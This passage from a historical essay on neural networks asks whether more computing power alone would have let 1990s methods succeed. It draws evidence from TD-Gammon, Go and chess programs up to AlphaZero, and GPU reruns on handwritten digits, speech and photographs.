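From the smallest network in the table to the largest, each doubling of both network size and training data removed a little under a tenth of the errors. At that rate, halving the error to about 16% would have taken seven more doublings. The network would have had a million hidden units and 18,000 hours of transcribed speech. Training would have required about 16,000 times as much computation, increasing the time on the Berkeley hardware from 21 days to more than 900 years. At the usual pace of growth in computing power at the time, a fast enough machine was about 25 years away.

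This calculation would have been discouraging in 1999, because IBM and others already had error rates below 16% on similar recordings. Ellis and Morgan also reported diminishing returns for their largest systems, so the true figure could have been higher still. The 8,000-unit network had used all 142 hours of available training data, so somebody would have had to transcribe more speech before the next doubling.

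One speech researcher did extrapolate a very similar curve, but he drew the opposite conclusion from the one that seems natural today. Moore (2001), in *There's No Data Like More Data*, took results from another group's recognizer, trained on up to 140 hours of broadcast news. Its error rate fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of hours. Extending the line to 10,000 hours, about as much speech as a ten-year-old has heard, gave an error rate of 12%. An error rate near zero would have required up to ten million hours, or a hundred human lifetimes.

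Moore concluded that researchers were wasting their data and needed better models that would make the line steeper. His line extrapolated the effect of more data on one existing method, so he could not tell from it what a much larger neural network would do with the same recordings. But he was right that a better method could change the slope. When neural networks overtook the older speech recognizers after 2009, researchers had changed both the networks and the computers they ran on.

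## TD-Gammon, and why its success was not repeated in chess and Go

Ellis and Morgan trained their largest speech network on all the transcribed recordings they had. A program that learns a game by playing against itself won't run out of labelled examples, because it can generate as many as its computing time allows, and the rules determine the result of every game. If such a program stops improving, the cause must be limited computing power or the method, not a shortage of labelled data.

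In the early 1990s, a neural network at IBM learned backgammon by playing against itself and came close to the level of the best human players. Other researchers tried the same approach on chess and Go, but their programs remained weak. About 25 years later, programs that learned entirely from self-play became the strongest in the world at both games.

### How TD-Gammon learned

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race 15 pieces each around a board of 24 points. Landing on a lone opposing piece sends it back to the start. A player who removes all 15 pieces before the opponent has removed any wins a "gammon", which counts double.

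*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) explains that looking many moves ahead, as chess programs did, was impractical in backgammon. There are 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so every turn multiplies the number of continuations by about 400. A program therefore has to judge a position well without looking far ahead. Tesauro's earlier network, Neurogammon, had learned to do this from moves chosen by experts, and it won the backgammon tournament at the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

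Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, then tried training a network without any expert moves. Of its 198 inputs, 192 described the points on the board, with four for each player at each point. Three of the four stood for one, two or three pieces, and the fourth gave the number beyond three. The other six inputs recorded the pieces that had been hit or removed and whose turn it was. The network had up to 40 hidden units and four outputs, which represented a normal win or a gammon for each side. The largest version had about 8,100 weights.

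The network chose the moves for both sides by scoring the position after each legal move and playing the move with the best score. It began with random weights, so it played randomly at first, and those games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people.

Only the end of the game shows who won, so the network needed some way to learn from the positions in between. Temporal-difference learning treats each new estimate as a slightly better-informed version of the one before. If the network gives White a 50% chance of winning and then 60% a move later, the first estimate was probably too low. Sutton (1988), who put the method in general form, traced it to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959. For one output, the weights change after each move by

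change in w = α (Y_{t+1} − Y_t) × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y_k, summed over k = 1 to t

Here Y_t is the network's estimate at move t, α is the step size, and ∇Y_k is the gradient of an earlier estimate, which backpropagation computes. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the difference between Y_{t+1} and Y_t also corrects earlier estimates. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y_{t+1}.

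Suppose the estimates for the first and second positions are 0.50 and 0.60, and White then wins. Suppose also that one weight had a gradient of 0.2 in the first position and 0.1 in the second, and that α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7, as in Tesauro's settings.

- After the second position, the estimate has risen by 0.10, so the weight changes by 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.002.
- After the win, the result is 1 and the last estimate was 0.60, a difference of 0.40. The sum is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.24, so the weight changes by 0.1 × 0.40 × 0.24 = 0.0096.

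More than half of the second change comes from the first position, so the network learns from the win about both positions at once.

Tesauro had expected little from training a single network on the whole game. But the best self-taught network won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program that human beginners beat about 40% of the time and experts beat about 75% of the time. An identical network trained on more than 15,000 positions labelled with an expert's choice of move won 59.4%. The self-taught network also matched Neurogammon, even though Neurogammon had hand-designed features for concepts such as blocking.

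In Tesauro's endgame experiments, networks trained on a fixed set of about 1,700 expert choices eventually stopped improving as he added hidden units, because they overfitted. Networks that learned by self-play improved with every increase in size that he tried, so a faster computer would have helped them more.

More computing power would also have been welcome. The smallest networks needed about 50,000 games and a few hours of training on an IBM workstation, while the one with 40 hidden units needed 200,000 games and two weeks. Both the number of games and the time per game grew in proportion to the number of weights, so training time grew with the square of the number of weights. Tesauro warned that this might limit how much he could improve the program simply by adding hidden units.

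### From intermediate player to grandmaster

Starting with TD-Gammon 1.0, Tesauro included Neurogammon's hand-designed features in the inputs. He later added a short search of the opponent's possible replies (two-ply), then extended it to the program's own next move (three-ply).

| Version | Year | Hidden units | Training games | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1991 | 40 | 200,000 | 1-ply | Equal to Neurogammon |
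| 1.0 | 1991 | 80 | 300,000 | 1-ply | Lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players |
| 2.0 | 1992 | 80 | 800,000 | 2-ply | Lost 7 points over 38 games against leading players |
| 2.1 | 1993 | 80 | 1.5 million | 2-ply | Lost 1 point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion |
| 3.0 | 1995 | 80 | 1.5 million | 3-ply | Won a 25-point match against Neil Kazaross |
| 3.1 | 1998 | 160 | over 6 million | 3-ply | Lost 8 points over 100 games against Malcolm Davis |

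These matches were too short to rank the versions reliably, because luck with the dice can easily outweigh a small difference in skill. Experts' opinions are better evidence. Kit Woolsey, one of the ten best players in the world, analysed dozens of the program's games and judged its sense of position far better than his own. Tournament players also largely gave up a standard opening move after TD-Gammon's analysis favoured another. Tesauro's *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) rated the program, using a shallow search, above the best human players and reported that several other programmers had repeated the success.

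The last version of TD-Gammon had four times as many hidden units as the first and trained on at least thirty times as many games, so its training took about 120 times as much compute or more. The learning rule stayed essentially the same. This is close to what the sufficiency reading predicts, though the features and the search also contributed, and Tesauro didn't measure each factor's effect separately in these matches.

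### The attempts in Go and chess

Go players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points to surround territory, and beginners often use a 9 by 9 board. A typical turn has around 200 legal moves, too many for a simple search. Backgammon has the same problem, so Go looked like a natural next step.

In *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski first copied Tesauro's approach on the small 9×9 board, using a plain network with 40 hidden units. This network needed 659,000 games to narrowly beat Wally, a weak free program. They then built a convolutional network with fewer than 500 weights that predicted who would own each point at the end of the game, so every finished game gave it 81 results to learn from instead of one. This second network narrowly beat Wally after 3,000 games of self-play.

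The saving in arithmetic was smaller, because a convolutional network uses each weight many times. If it used all 500 weights at all 81 points, it needed about 12 times as many multiplications per position as the plain network. Even so, assuming games of similar length, the better design cut the total number of multiplications at least 18-fold in 1994, a large gain from method alone.

Another network with this design trained first against Wally and then against The Many Faces of Go, a commercial program. It reliably beat the commercial program at a low level of play, still far below that of a good amateur. Schraudolph and colleagues expected the computation needed to evaluate every legal move to remain a burden. They also found that the network learned slowly from self-play alone because it never played a skilled opponent.

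Thrun noted that the chess programs that had learned from the results of games were all still weaker than GNU-Chess, a free program that researchers used as a benchmark. His own program, NeuroChess (1995), had more help than TD-Gammon. According to *NeuroChess*, a web page about the program, it described a position by 175 hand-written features and used GNU-Chess's search. One network learned from 120,000 grandmaster games how positions tend to develop, and this guided the training of a second network, which evaluated positions. The Chessprogramming wiki reports that NeuroChess beat GNU-Chess in only about 13% of games when both looked two half-moves ahead.

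Thrun also found that his network took about a hundred times as long to evaluate a position as GNU-Chess did. Under normal time limits, GNU-Chess would have searched further ahead and done better still. But the network's slowness doesn't explain why NeuroChess lost when both programs searched to the same depth. Its evaluations were worse, although more training might have improved them.

KnightCap, by Jonathan Baxter, Andrew Tridgell and Lex Weaver (1998), did much better. It combined temporal-difference learning with a normal chess search, and adjusted its evaluation of the position at the end of the best line it had found instead of the position on the board. It started with only sensible values for the pieces. After 308 games in three days on an internet chess server, its rating rose from 1650 to 2150, the level of a strong club player. But KnightCap evaluated positions with a weighted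 sum of hand-designed features, without a hidden layer, so this was not a success for neural networks. It also learned by playing against humans and other programs, and a version trained by self-play was far weaker.

In 2006, Matthews's *Using Temporal Difference Learning to Train Players of Nondeterministic Board Games* still described the approach as having had "little success" in games without dice, such as chess and Go.

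### Was backgammon simply an easier game to learn?

Pollack and Blair, in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* (1996), argued that backgammon itself and the way self-play was set up mattered more than the learning method. They trained a network of about 4,000 weights without backpropagation or temporal differences. Their program made a copy of the current champion with small random changes to all the weights, and the two played a short match. If the copy won enough games, the program moved the champion's weights slightly towards the copy's. After many rounds, the champion won about 40% of its games against Pubeval, a benchmark program by Tesauro, and it once reached 45%.

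Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, replied that this network was much weaker than his 1992 networks. One of the same size won nearly 56% in the same test, and his largest won 60%. He estimated the gap at 400 to 550 points on the backgammon rating scale, roughly the difference between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated the experiment, his best result was 41%, and the weights had stayed very small. The curve that each hidden unit applies is almost straight near zero, so a network with tiny weights can only add up its inputs, as if it had no hidden layer. It can learn that a lone piece is usually bad, but not that this depends on where the other pieces are.

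Tesauro was right that the learning method mattered, but Pollack and Blair had shown that random changes could get a network surprisingly far in backgammon. Tesauro had partly explained why three years earlier. TD-Gammon first learned a simple weighted sum of its inputs, which alone played better than a typical beginner. He expected such a sum to play very badly in chess or Go, where the value of a piece depends much more on the pieces around it.

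Tesauro also thought the dice helped because they made the network train on varied positions, ensured that even random games ended, and made the chance of winning change smoothly between similar positions. In chess, a small difference between two positions can turn a win into a loss.

Schraudolph and colleagues tested the value of variety by making their network choose its moves partly at random. Its play remained weak, so a lack of variety was not the only obstacle. They could not make the value of a Go position smoother. Later programs mastered chess and Go without dice, using only some randomness in their choice of training moves. The dice therefore explain why backgammon took little computation to learn, but they were not necessary for learning chess and Go.

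### What the later programs added

Giraffe, a chess program that Matthew Lai wrote for a master's thesis in 2015, is the closest to a rerun of the 1990s experiments. It used KnightCap's learning rule but replaced the weighted sum with a network of several layers and rectified linear units. Its inputs were still hand-designed descriptions of the board. After three days of training on two ten-core processors, it played at about the level of an international master, the title below grandmaster. That was much stronger than NeuroChess but well below the best hand-built chess programs of 2015.

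In March 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. It combined deep convolutional networks with Monte Carlo tree search, a method from 2006. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, credits tree search with a large improvement in Go programs, but adds that they then stayed at the level of strong amateurs for years. Tree search without good networks was therefore not enough to beat the best professionals either.

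The search builds a tree of possible continuations and gradually concentrates on the better ones. One network suggests moves and another estimates who is winning. In the version DeepMind later used, each pass through the tree follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result found for the move so far, P is the network's initial probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves together, and c is a constant. Suppose c = 1 and the search has made 100 tries. Move A has Q = 0.50, P = 0.6 and 89 tries, so its score is 0.50 + 6/90 = 0.57. Move B has Q = 0.45, P = 0.4 and only 11 tries, so its score is 0.45 + 4/12 = 0.78, and the search tries B next. A move that keeps turning out badly soon loses this advantage.

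AlphaGo first learned to imitate moves from about 30 million positions in human games, and then improved by self-play. AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games. It trained its network to predict the moves chosen by its search and the eventual winner of each game. The improved network made later searches better, which gave the network better moves to learn from. AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. DeepMind also trained a network of the same kind on human games, which was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program defeated it within a day of training. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In chess it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, after about four hours of training on thousands of special-purpose chips.

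Like TD-Gammon, AlphaGo Zero used self-play and a network that judges positions, but its search, networks and training targets were different. TD-Gammon learned from the difference between successive estimates, while AlphaGo Zero trained its estimates directly on the final result, which Tesauro had described in 1992 as the special case λ = 1. Richard Sutton, who developed TD-Gammon's learning method, told Mitchell that the program's achievement "was done again on a larger scale" with AlphaGo and perfected with AlphaZero. This sounds as though more computing power was enough to extend his method to Go, but it leaves out the changes in design.

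### How much more compute they used

The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, except for Giraffe. The Giraffe figure assumes that its processors ran at 17% of their maximum speed, and it could be several times too high or too low.

| Program | Year | Game | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with TD-Gammon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | 1992 | Backgammon | 1.8 × 10^13 | 1 |
| Giraffe | 2015 | Chess | about 3 × 10^16 | 1,700 times |
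| AlphaGo | 2016 | Go | 1.9 × 10^21 | 100 million times |
| AlphaZero | 2017 | Chess, shogi, Go | 3.7 × 10^22 | 2 billion times |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Go | 3.4 × 10^23 | 19 billion times |

Most of the increase in compute went into a far larger network and into search, and hardly any into playing more games. The largest AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games, about twenty times as many as TD-Gammon 2.1. But evaluating a single position took about 17 billion multiply-adds, roughly a million times as many as in TD-Gammon, and AlphaGo Zero did this up to 1,600 times before each move.

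ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of 1997, could have trained Giraffe in about two days, at the 17% efficiency assumed for AlexNet. The processor that trained LeNet-5 would have taken about 90 years. A self-taught chess network of master strength was therefore out of reach for an ordinary researcher in the 1990s, but not for an organization with the best hardware. Training AlphaGo on ASCI Red would have taken more than 250 years.

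In 2019 David Wu's KataGo overtook a leading program of the AlphaGo Zero type with about a fiftieth of the computation. One of its methods was to predict the owner of every point on the board, as Schraudolph and colleagues' network had done 25 years before. But a fiftieth of AlphaGo Zero's computation would still have taken ASCI Red about a thousand years. For Go at the highest level, this is very strong evidence for the necessity reading, unless somebody finds a method that needs drastically less computation.

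### Could the old method have used that much compute?

The stronger claim, that only computing power was missing, implies that Tesauro's method would have mastered Go on AlphaGo Zero's computers. Nobody appears to have tried that, but DeepMind did test some of the changes between the two methods separately.

DeepMind trained four network designs for AlphaGo Zero on the same set of self-play games, then had them play each other with equal thinking time. It measured the results in Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of games and a 600-point lead about 97%. The older design had separate convolutional networks for choosing moves and for judging positions. Adding residual connections, which let signals skip layers and make very deep networks trainable, gained over 600 points. Using a single network for both jobs gained about 600 more. The residual networks also had more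 layers and so took more computation to train, so the first gain wasn't due to method alone.

Search made a larger difference. The finished AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the move its network ranked highest. Without search, it was slightly weaker than the first AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion Fan Hui, a professional. Even the lower rating overstates how well the old approach would have done, because the network had learned from moves chosen by search.

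In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones kept the method fixed and varied the compute. He trained AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. On each board, networks with too little compute played no better than at random. Above a threshold, playing strength rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, until play was perfect. Each step up in board size raised the threshold about fourfold and the compute needed for perfect play about sevenfold.

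This suggests how the researchers of the 1990s could have been misled, because a good method looks like a bad one on a computer too slow to reach the threshold. Plaat recalls that most people thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate for games, and that the master's theses of "stubborn students" had confirmed this. But Jones's networks all used the method of 2017, so his results can't show that TD-Gammon's method would have improved in the same way.

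His 500 points per tenfold increase can also be used to roughly estimate the value of the changes in network design. If the same rate applied to Go, which is far from certain, the 1,200 points that DeepMind gained would equal about 250 times as much compute, a large factor but far smaller than the 19-billion-fold increase since TD-Gammon. The estimate also understates the value of the newer designs, because AlphaGo Zero's largest network had 79 layers with adjustable weights, and nobody in the 1990s could have trained a plain network that deep, however fast the computer.

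This kind of search was in use well before its success in 2006. Schraudolph and colleagues mention a 1993 program by Bernd Brügmann that chose Go moves by trying out random continuations. Its play was respectable but inefficient. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (1996) describes a backgammon program that played out many games from each candidate move and chose the move with the best average result. This cut the errors of some players by a factor of five or more, but it took so much calculation that Tesauro and Galperin ran it on IBM parallel supercomputers. To save time, they also dropped unpromising moves early, a first step towards concentrating the search on the best ones.

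This history supports the discovery reading, because people had part of the idea early but exploring it freely took too much computing power. Jones's work suggests that researchers in the 1990s could still have tried something like AlphaZero on a tiny game, if they had thought of it. By his sevenfold rule, perfect play on a 3 by 3 Hex board takes about 100,000 times less compute than on a 9 by 9 board, which needed only a few hours on one graphics processor. A workstation like Tesauro's could have handled the smallest boards.

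In backgammon, it is nearly right to say that more computing power was enough. The basic method of 1991 became superhuman with more training, a few hand-designed features and a short search, on computers that IBM already had. In Go, the claim that more computing power was necessary is much better supported. Schraudolph and colleagues had plenty of examples and knew about convolution, but they lacked both the computing power and the method that could turn that power into strong play.

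## Old methods rerun on graphics processors

Around 2010, researchers working on handwritten digits and speech used graphics processors to run networks and training methods that would have been familiar in the 1990s. They came closer to running an old method on new hardware than researchers have in Go.

### Plain networks on handwritten digits

By 2010 the best results on MNIST came from convolutional networks, elaborate support vector machines and networks that used pretraining. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether any of these techniques were necessary. Plain networks with many layers had a bad reputation, partly because the error signal tends to shrink as it passes back through the layers. Cireşan and his colleagues suspected that these networks might just need more training. Testing this properly would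 have taken weeks or months on an ordinary processor, and they found no published attempt.

They trained five plain networks with two to nine hidden layers, without convolution or pretraining. They used on-line backpropagation, which changes the weights after every image, and gradually reduced the step size from 0.001 to 0.000001. Each unit applied the function y = 1.7159 tanh(0.6666x), an S-shaped curve centred on zero that LeCun and colleagues had used in 1998. The starting weights were random numbers between −0.05 and 0.05.

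| Units in each hidden layer | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 500 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| Nine layers of 1,000 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits. The previous records were 39 and 40, both set by convolutional networks. Cireşan and colleagues called their result significantly better, but a difference of four or five digits could easily be luck. More importantly, plain networks now matched convolutional ones. In 1998 the plain network with 1,000 hidden units had made almost five times as many mistakes as LeNet-5.

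The computer had a GTX 280 graphics card, which ran backpropagation 40 times as fast as the main processor. Cireşan and his colleagues estimated that the processors of the 1990s were at least 20 times slower than that main processor. On those figures, the largest network would have taken about six months on an ordinary processor of 2010 and more than ten years on one from the 1990s. Even the smallest would have needed about two years in the 1990s, so most researchers could not have trained networks like these then.

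Some researchers in the 1990s had enough computing power to train these networks. Four of the boards that the Berkeley speech group built in that decade could process over a billion connections per second, compared with at most five billion for the graphics card. If the boards had kept up that speed while changing the weights after every image, they could have trained the network with 3.26 million weights in about nine days, less than half the time the group spent on its largest speech network.

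The training method was old, but it was closer to the practice of 1998 than to that of 1986. In a layer of 1,000 units, starting weights from this range have a standard deviation of 0.029, and the slope of the activation function at zero is 1.14. Each layer therefore multiplies the typical size of the error signal by about √1000 × 0.029 × 1.14, or 1.04, so the signal can pass through nine layers almost unchanged. With the activation function of 1986, whose slope is at most 0.25, the factor would have been at most 0.23, and the first layer would have learned almost nothing from the same starting weights.

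### How deformation turns computing power into data

These networks benefited from deformed training images as well as from the graphics card. At the start of every pass, a program deformed all 60,000 training images in a new way, changing their proportions, rotating or slanting the digits, and warping them elastically. By the end, the largest network had trained on tens of millions of different images. Cireşan and colleagues said that a network with 12 million weights did not overfit because hardly any image came up twice.

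Simard and colleagues invented elastic deformation to imitate the small uncontrolled movements of a writer's hand. Their program gives each pixel a random horizontal and vertical displacement. It then blurs the displacements so that neighbouring pixels move together, and multiplies them by a constant that sets the strength of the warping. Finally, it gives each pixel of the new image the grey value found at that pixel's displaced position in the old image.

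That point usually falls between pixels, so the program interpolates. Suppose the displacement is 1.75 pixels to the right and half a pixel down, and the four surrounding pixels have values 3 and 7 in the upper row and 5 and 9 in the lower. Three quarters of the way across, the upper row gives 3 + 0.75 × 4 = 6 and the lower row gives 5 + 0.75 × 4 = 8. The point is halfway between the rows, so the new value is 7.

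A slightly warped 3 is still a 3, so every new image comes with a correct label. Extra computing time can therefore produce more labelled examples, which is normally impossible. But the deformations also rely on human knowledge of handwriting. Cireşan and his colleagues, for example, rotated or slanted most digits by up to 15 degrees, but 1s and 7s by only half as much, because the two look alike.

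The same group later trained small plain networks with and without deformation to measure how much it had contributed (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*). The table shows their results alongside those from 2003 and 2010.

| Network | No deformation | Simple deformation (such as shifting and slanting) | With elastic deformation |
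|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 800 hidden units (2003) | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Plain, 800 hidden units (2011) | 1.7–1.9% | not reported | 0.6–0.7% |
| Plain, 12.11 million weights (2010) | not reported | not reported | 0.35% |
| Convolutional (2003) | not reported | 0.6% | 0.4% |

A small plain network misread about 180 of 10,000 test digits without deformation and about 70 with it. The much larger network of 2010 misread 35. Deformation removed about 110 errors, and the increase in size removed about 35 more. These effects can't be separated, though, because the large network depended on deformation. Cireşan and colleagues called deformation "essential" in 2011 for keeping networks of this size from overfitting.

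They did not report how the large network did without deformed images. The nearest comparison is a network that Ruslan Salakhutdinov and a colleague published in 2007, the largest plain one before 2010. Its error rate was 1% without any built-in knowledge of images, but it used pretraining and passed its output to a second classifier. Plain backpropagation on fast hardware would therefore probably have had an error rate between 1% and 2% without deformed images. LeNet-5 had reached 0.95% in 1998 when trained only on the original images.

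The 2011 paper also reported a new record, set by combining networks. The researchers trained six more copies of the best network from 2010, each on digits rescaled to a different width, and averaged the outputs of all seven. The combination misread 0.31% of the digits, compared with 0.35% to 0.52% for the individual networks. Seven networks with a single hidden layer of 800 units, combined in the same way, misread 0.43%. These seven had fewer than half as many weights in total as the best single network, so neither great depth nor great size was needed to come close to the record.

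### Whether the 1990s could have used deformation

Deforming training images was a well-known technique in the 1990s. LeCun and colleagues had used it for LeNet-5, and Simard and colleagues cite a 1996 paper by Larry Yaeger and others, who had done something similar for a character reader. Elastic deformation was new in 2003, but it needs only random numbers, blurring and interpolation. Deforming the whole MNIST training set took 93 seconds on the main processor of the 2010 computer, so it might have taken half an hour in the 1990s, which is much less time than the training itself took.

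Researchers in the 1990s lacked the computing power to make full use of the deformed images. LeNet-5's entire training used little more than a million images, counting repeats. A network limited to a million training steps gains little from having tens of millions of different images.

A strict rerun of the 1998 methods would allow faster hardware and larger networks but not elastic deformation. The best guide to its result is the 1.1% error rate that Simard and colleagues' plain network reached with simple deformation. A network with more layers would probably have done better, but nobody seems to have published that experiment. Switching from simple to elastic deformation also cut the error rate of Simard and colleagues' convolutional network from 0.6% to 0.4%, so the change removed about a third of the remaining errors in both kinds of network.

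Cireşan and his colleagues concluded in 2010 that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", although they expected the future to belong to methods that combined both. For digits, this is a fair reading of their results. More computing power was nearly all the old methods needed, with elastic deformation as the main exception. But MNIST suits elastic deformation unusually well, because each image holds one digit, centred and scaled to a standard size, and a simple formula can imitate most of the ways people's handwriting differs.

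### Speech recognition without deformed data

Speech offers a cleaner test in one respect, because the researchers used real recordings without deforming them. In 2011 Seide, Li and Yu, a group at Microsoft, trained deep networks on Switchboard, 309 hours of transcribed telephone conversations. Their paper, *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, reported that the word error rate on a standard test fell from 27.4% to 18.5% when the networks replaced Gaussian mixtures, the usual statistical model of speech sounds, and the rest of the recognizer stayed the same.

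The network had seven hidden layers of 2,048 units and about 45 million weights. Its units used the same activation function as those of 1986. It was pretrained, which most people then considered necessary for deep networks. Deng, Acero and colleagues had recommended pretraining in *Context-Dependent Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* as a robust and often helpful way to initialize a network. Their own network had made 16% fewer errors than the older method on spoken business searches.

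*Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription* (Seide, Li and colleagues, 2011) then tested whether pretraining was needed. The researchers trained networks of different depths with and without it, and tested them on a second set of calls, where the Gaussian mixtures had an error rate of 23.6%. With two or three hidden layers, networks that started from random weights had error rates nearly two percentage points higher than pretrained ones. With seven layers, the difference was only 0.3 points, or about 17.4% against 17.1%. They concluded that pretraining "helps but is not critical".

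So a network with the kind of units used in 1986, trained by plain backpropagation from random weights, made about a quarter fewer errors than the method that had outperformed neural networks in the 1990s. Lack of data doesn't explain why nobody had done this earlier, because the edition of Switchboard that the group used dates from 1997. The older method needed 2,000 more hours of recordings, as well as adaptation to each speaker, to reach an error rate of 18.6% on the first test, close to the network's 18.5%.

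The computing power was new. Training the full system took about 20 passes through the recordings and 30 days of processing on one or two graphics cards. If the system divided speech into the usual 100 slices per second, its training took about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, slightly more than AlexNet's did. The Berkeley group's four boards would have needed about three years to do this, even if a network this size had fitted on them.

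Two design changes also mattered, and the first was depth. Seide and colleagues compared the seven-layer network with one that had a single hidden layer and the same number of weights. The error rate was 22.4% with one layer and 17.1% with seven. Widening the single layer to about 16,000 units lowered its error only to 22.1%. In the 1990s Ellis and Morgan had put all their extra computing power into widening a single layer, and these figures suggest that further widening would soon have stopped helping.

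The other change was in the outputs. Ellis and Morgan's network chose among 54 speech sounds, while the Microsoft network chose among 9,304 variants of sounds, which depended on the sounds before and after. According to Seide and colleagues, researchers had long assumed that a network could not model thousands of variants accurately, and dropping that assumption was critical to the improvement. But connecting 2,048 hidden units to 9,304 outputs takes 19 million weights, about eight times as many as the largest Berkeley network had in total. This is good support for the discovery reading, because it would have been hard to find out in 1999 that the assumption was wrong.

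Even on graphics processors, training was too slow for the first successful groups to test which parts of their method mattered. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, recalled that these groups all used small variations on one recipe, which rested on "a lot of intuitive guesses". Pretraining had given researchers the good reason they needed to try deep networks, but they later found that it was largely unnecessary when they had plenty of labelled speech. It did little more than bring the starting weights to about the right scale, which could be done in simpler ways.

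Other companies soon repeated the result with far more data. *Application Of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks To Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Jaitly and Nguyen, 2012) describes networks trained at Google on 5,870 hours of voice searches and 1,400 hours of YouTube recordings. The pretrained networks again beat the best Gaussian-mixture system on the voice searches.

Of the reruns, the Microsoft experiment comes closest to confirming, on a commercially important task, that more computing power would have been enough. The learning rule and the units were old, the recordings had been available for more than a decade, and more computing power makes a larger network possible. The main reservation is that many networks of the 1980s and 1990s started from weights that were too small. Deng and colleagues pointed out that backpropagation works from random weights only if their scale is right.

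### Plain networks on photographs

Photographs are a much harder test. No formula can turn a picture of one dog into a picture of another dog from a different angle. Programs can flip photographs or crop them differently, but these changes cover only a small part of the variation among real scenes.

In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) could find no published ImageNet result for a plain network, so they trained some themselves on a single graphics card. Every unit in the first layer of these networks received the entire image, with no convolution. The rest of the method was modern, including rectified linear units, normalization in every layer, a 2023 replacement for ordinary gradient descent and a technique that blends pairs of training images. The better version also had connections that skip layers. They described the simpler version, with normalization but no skip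 connections, as the minimum that trained reliably at every size.

The table shows the percentage of test images that the networks classified correctly. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 very small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats and trucks, and ImageNet has a thousand kinds.

| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, no altered images, 100 passes | 58.1% | 8.7% |
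| Plain, altered images, 5,000 passes | 75.4% | 31.7% |
| Plain, first trained on 12 million other labelled photographs without alterations | 69.9% | 15.2% |
| Larger plain network, first trained on the same 12 million with alterations | 94.2% | 43.3% |
| ResNet18, a convolutional network from 2015 | 93.2% | 69.7% |

A plain network can do well on CIFAR-10 if it is trained on enough labelled photographs. On ImageNet it was still far behind the convolutional network, although the comparison is slightly unfair because Bachmann and his colleagues shrank the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels for the plain networks only. Averaging the predictions for 100 different crops of each test image raised the plain networks' best score to 51.5%, compared with about 60% for AlexNet in 2012.

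The best plain network had 124 million weights and trained for about four days, making 800 passes over 12 million photographs. This took about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, 15 times as much compute as AlexNet, and the network also had ten times as many labelled photographs and a decade of better methods. These advantages did not make up for the lack of convolution, so the success of plain networks on digits is a poor guide to their performance on photographs.

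More compute would also have been of limited use without more training images. Bachmann and colleagues worked out how best to divide extra compute between a bigger network and more images. For plain networks, the best number of weights grew as the 0.35th power of compute and the best number of images as the 0.65th. With ten times the compute, the best plain network is about 2.2 times as large and trains on about 4.5 times as many images. For transformers, both grow about 3.2 times. A plain network has to learn from examples what convolution builds in, so the amount of data it needs grows faster with compute than it does for other designs.

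Altered images matter here too. One network in the table trained first on 12 million unaltered photographs, and it did worse on CIFAR-10 than a similar network trained only on altered copies of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Bachmann and his colleagues concluded that the alterations do more than enlarge the training set. The network also learns from them which differences between images to ignore, as networks did from warped digits in 2010.

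Convolution was also an old method, and it was better suited to photographs. In *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues trained convolutional networks on graphics processors by simple backpropagation, without pretraining or hand-designed features. The networks misclassified 19.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the best published result at the time. The best plain network of 2023 trained only on the same photographs misclassified 24.6%, despite its modern components. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012), Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber reported matching human performance on traffic signs.

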